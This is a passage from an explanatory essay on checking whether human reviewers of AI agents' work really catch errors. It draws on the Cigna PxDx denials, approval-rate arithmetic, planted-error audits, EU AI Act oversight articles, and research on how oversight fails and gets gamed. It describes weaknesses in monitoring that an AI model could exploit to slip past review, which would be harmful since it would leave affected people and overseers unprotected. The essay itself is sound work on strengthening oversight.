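Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and never prevented care, because the reviews came after treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of a proposed class action over PxDx to proceed. Courthouse News reports that the judge pointed to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. Three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts,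 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. A *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, gives November 30, 2027 as the trial date.

An organisation whose reviewers have slowly stopped reading would produce the same kind of record as PxDx did, with a qualified person's name on every decision. PxDx is a fixed list rather than an AI agent, and its reviewers did not gradually lose interest. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created it, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

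### What ordinary records can show

Most organisations already have some evidence about their reviewers, or could easily collect it.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Sudden changes, or large differences between reviewers with similar work | Whether the approvals were right |
| Time per review | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the work | Whether the reviewer was thinking during a long one |
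| Changes and rejections | That the reviewer engaged with some of the work | Whether the changes improved it |
| Requests for more evidence | Which points the reviewer looked into | Whether they understood the answer |
| Later re-checks of a random sample | Errors that got past the reviewer | Errors that both people missed |

The approval rate is the easiest to collect and the least informative. Let q be the agent's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The approval rate is then

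1 − qc − (1 − q)f.

A manager who knows only the approval rate can't work out the other three numbers. Each of these reviewers approves 97% of 1,000 reports:

| Reviewer | Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Sound work rejected | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Finds some errors | 10% | 30% | 0% | 70 |
| Rejects 3% of reports at random | 20% | 3% | 3% | 194 |

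A manager learns more by comparing reviewers. If two reviewers receive reports at random from the same queue, and over several hundred reports one rejects 1% and the other 8%, at least one of them is missing errors or rejecting sound work.

Review times are most useful when the manager compares them with the length and difficulty of the work. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word report takes 12 and a half minutes to read, so a reviewer who spends two minutes on every report, whatever its length, isn't reading the long ones in full. The reviewer may be sensibly tracing the two figures that matter, so the manager should ask before drawing a conclusion. Long review times are weaker evidence of how well the work was checked, since people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent almost six minutes on average on code whose defects they missed. Averages can also mislead, because if nine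 reviews take ten seconds each and one stays open for 50 minutes over lunch, the average is just over five minutes even though the typical review took ten seconds.

Changes and rejections show that a reviewer is intervening, but not that the interventions help. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A reviewer could pass that test by overruling the algorithm at random. American judges often overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. Green cites evidence that they frequently do so to detain people the algorithm would have released, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An auditor therefore has to check whether samples of both rejections and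 approvals were right.

Asking for more evidence is harder to do without having read the work. A reviewer who asks why a report uses last year's exchange rate has read at least that line. Reviewers who can open the sources themselves have less need to ask, so the records should also show which sources they opened. At Cigna, a record of which patient files the doctors opened would have been better evidence of real review than any approval rate.

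The best evidence about real errors comes from re-checks, in which a second person reviews a random sample without knowing what the first one decided. Suppose a reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 reports, and 24 of the 30 rejected reports did contain an error. A second reviewer examines 200 of the approved reports and finds errors in five, or 2.5%. That suggests about 24 missed errors among all 970, so the first reviewer caught roughly half of the errors. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. If the second reviewer notices only 60% of errors, the best estimate drops to about 37%.

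The second reviewer also needs to look at the work differently from the first. In the fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh describe, a reviewer who re-checked only the final figures would have passed the agent's faulty method. Nick van Terheyden, a Cigna patient, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, but an independent outside reviewer found the test necessary.

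### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

A manager can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. A reviewer whose true rate was 46% would catch 14 or more only about one time in 40. Planted errors can also keep reviewers attentive.

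Natural errors would take much more work to count. If the agent errs in 1% of its reports, the manager needs about 2,000 reviewed reports to get 20 errors, and someone has to check all 2,000 thoroughly to find them. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours.

Seeding errors in a larger share of reports gives a quicker answer but can make the reviewer look better than they are, because frequent errors may make them more alert. Readers of mammograms missed far fewer cancers in a test full of cancers than in ordinary clinical work. To plant 20 errors, the manager needs only 400 reports if one in 20 is seeded, but about 2,000 if one in 100 is. The lower rate is more realistic, and nobody has to search the 1,980 unseeded reports. The manager should also spread the seeded errors over busy weeks and late afternoons, because a test on a quiet morning measures the reviewer's best performance.

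Twenty seeds are too few to reliably show whether a reviewer's catch rate has changed. If the reviewer catches ten of 20 in the next quarter, the fall from 14 could easily be chance. With 100 seeds and 70 caught, the interval narrows to about 60–79%. It takes far fewer seeds to discover that nobody is reading. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors has only about a 0.2% chance of missing five in a row, and one who catches half has about a 3% chance.

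The result depends on which errors the manager plants. Suppose ten of the 20 planted errors are wrong figures, of which the reviewer catches nine, and ten are missing facts, of which the reviewer catches five. The reviewer has caught 70% of the planted errors, but if 80% of the agent's real errors are missing facts, the catch rate on real work is about 58%. The manager should also count how much sound work the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

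The manager can compare the estimate from the seeded errors with the one from the re-check. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 24 real errors in 1,000 reports. If that was 70% of them, there were about 34 errors and the reviewer missed about ten, but the estimate from the re-check was 24 missed. The seeded errors may have been easier to spot than the agent's own, or the gap could be chance because the samples are so small. A larger re-check would help the manager find out which.

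### Gaming and surveillance

People can improve most of these numbers without reviewing any better. Under a minimum review time, a reviewer can leave the report open and answer email. Reviewers with a target for changes may move commas, and those with a target for rejections may reject sound work. Colleagues can warn one another what the latest planted error looks like. Managers also have reason to game the figures, because planting easy errors gives them a high catch rate to show a regulator. Someone who isn't responsible for the review team's results should therefore choose the planted errors and the reports to re-check. Random re-checks are the hardest to game, because reviewers can't tell which reports someone else will read.

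Measuring review also means monitoring people at work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues which found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. To estimate a catch rate, a company needs only the reviewers' decisions on planted and re-checked work, and perhaps a list of the sources they opened. It doesn't need to record their screens, keystrokes or eye movements.

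Individual scores can also be unfair. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average will catch 11 or fewer of 20 planted errors about 11% of the time. In a team of ten equally good reviewers, the chance that at least one scores that badly is about 70%, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would often be punishing bad luck. Pooling the team's results avoids this and gives a more precise estimate, but it can hide one person who approves everything. A reasonable compromise is to report results by team and look at an individual only after a clear signal, such as five planted errors missed in a row. The manager should then check that person's workload first. The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where.

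### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is used for. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. The same model could therefore fall under the rules in one department but not in another.

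*Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For some biometric identification systems, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

*Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

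Neither article requires anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, how long they take, how often they override the system or whether those overrides are correct. For each ability in Article 14, the table compares the paperwork a company might offer with a test an auditor could request, though the article doesn't require these tests.

| What overseers must be able to do | Possible paperwork | Possible test |
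|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | A training certificate | Ask them to predict which sample cases the system will get wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Count how many planted errors they catch |
| Interpret the output correctly | A manual | Ask them to explain several real outputs |
| Disregard or override the output | A description of the override button | Re-check a sample of overrides and approvals |
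| Interrupt the system safely | A description of the stop button | Run an unannounced drill and time it |

Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, so a company that uses a training course to make its reviewers aware of the bias may not have prevented it. IAPP reports that teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that is enough. A regulator could reasonably reply that a company that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know whether anyone can oversee the system "effectively", the word Article 14 uses. Technical standards may eventually settle what counts as good evidence, but the Council of the European Union acknowledges in the text of a law amending the Act that work on them is running late.

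That law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk rules. The EU published it on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Companies have at least a year before the duties apply to find out how well their reviewers perform.

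### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on government algorithms, and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm when nobody checks whether it works. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cited evidence that people could do what was required of them.

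The rules cause harm by letting an agency use an algorithm that people distrust. When people object that the algorithm makes mistakes or ignores something important, the agency can answer them by adding a human reviewer. If the reviewer can't reliably correct the mistakes, the public is no safer, but the agency now has a defence. Green's examples include the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

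Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and other predictions, which a reviewer often can't check against a source, so it may understate how well people can check an agent's finished report. Green also mentions a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania whose errors staff often overrode, and accepts that better design could improve oversight. Green's main proposal would be useful even if people were good reviewers. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government body would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. A trial with planted errors could provide some of that evidence before the system affects anyone.

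A reviewer can also protect the people who built or bought the system by taking the blame for its failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the reviewer to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank operators used to estimate it gave false information. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but argues that they took the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent.

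Both arguments apply to a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy" and disciplined two of them, but he had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the police leadership and the suppliers are more responsible, because they chose to deploy such a system.

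### Time, authority and a named person

Organisations can avoid creating such scapegoats by giving reviewers what they need to do the job. In a report published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh recommend that organisations provide dedicated time, training and staff for overseeing agents, and count oversight as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. They also recommend deciding in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Contracts with suppliers, they say, should guarantee access to incident records and the right to an independent assessment. Passi and Singh base these recommendations largely on fieldwork in one laboratory and haven't tested whether they help reviewers catch more errors, but an auditor can easily check whether an organisation follows them.

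An auditor can calculate whether reviewers have enough time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 reports a month takes about 167 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. A company that allows 20 hours gives reviewers a little over a minute per report, and training won't make up the difference. To judge whether reviewers have real authority, the auditor could ask when one of them last stopped the agent, how long it took and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody has ever used the stop button, the auditor should ask whether a reviewer who missed a deadline by using it would get into trouble.

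Even with enough time, a reviewer may catch only a third of the errors. Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Naming a reviewer is still useful, even if it seems pointless or unfair, because that person can also stop the agent, arrange repairs, and explain a decision to the person it harmed. The signature on van Terheyden's denial letter helped ProPublica connect one patient's bill to the internal figures for the doctor who signed the letter.

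If nobody is responsible for what an agent does, the people it affects may have no one to ask for help. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what an agent did, but only two clearly described ways to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described ways for people to challenge one. The sample isn't representative and covers only public documents, so many companies may have procedures they don't describe. Even a detailed log is little use to someone whose booking an agent has cancelled if nobody has the job of reading the log and restoring the booking.

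It is fairest to hold responsible whoever controls the conditions of the review. The Delaware lawyer who filed invented citations could have looked them up in minutes, so the court had good reason to hold that lawyer responsible. A doctor with 3,000 denials to sign in a day can't examine them all, so the executive who set up the process should answer for the resulting errors, though the doctor can still answer for signing. When an AI agent does the work, the organisation could name a reviewer for each decision and a senior manager for the whole process, and require the manager to publish the estimated catch rate and the hours allowed for review. If the manager provides 20 hours for 167 hours of work, the reviewer can point to that figure after missing an error.
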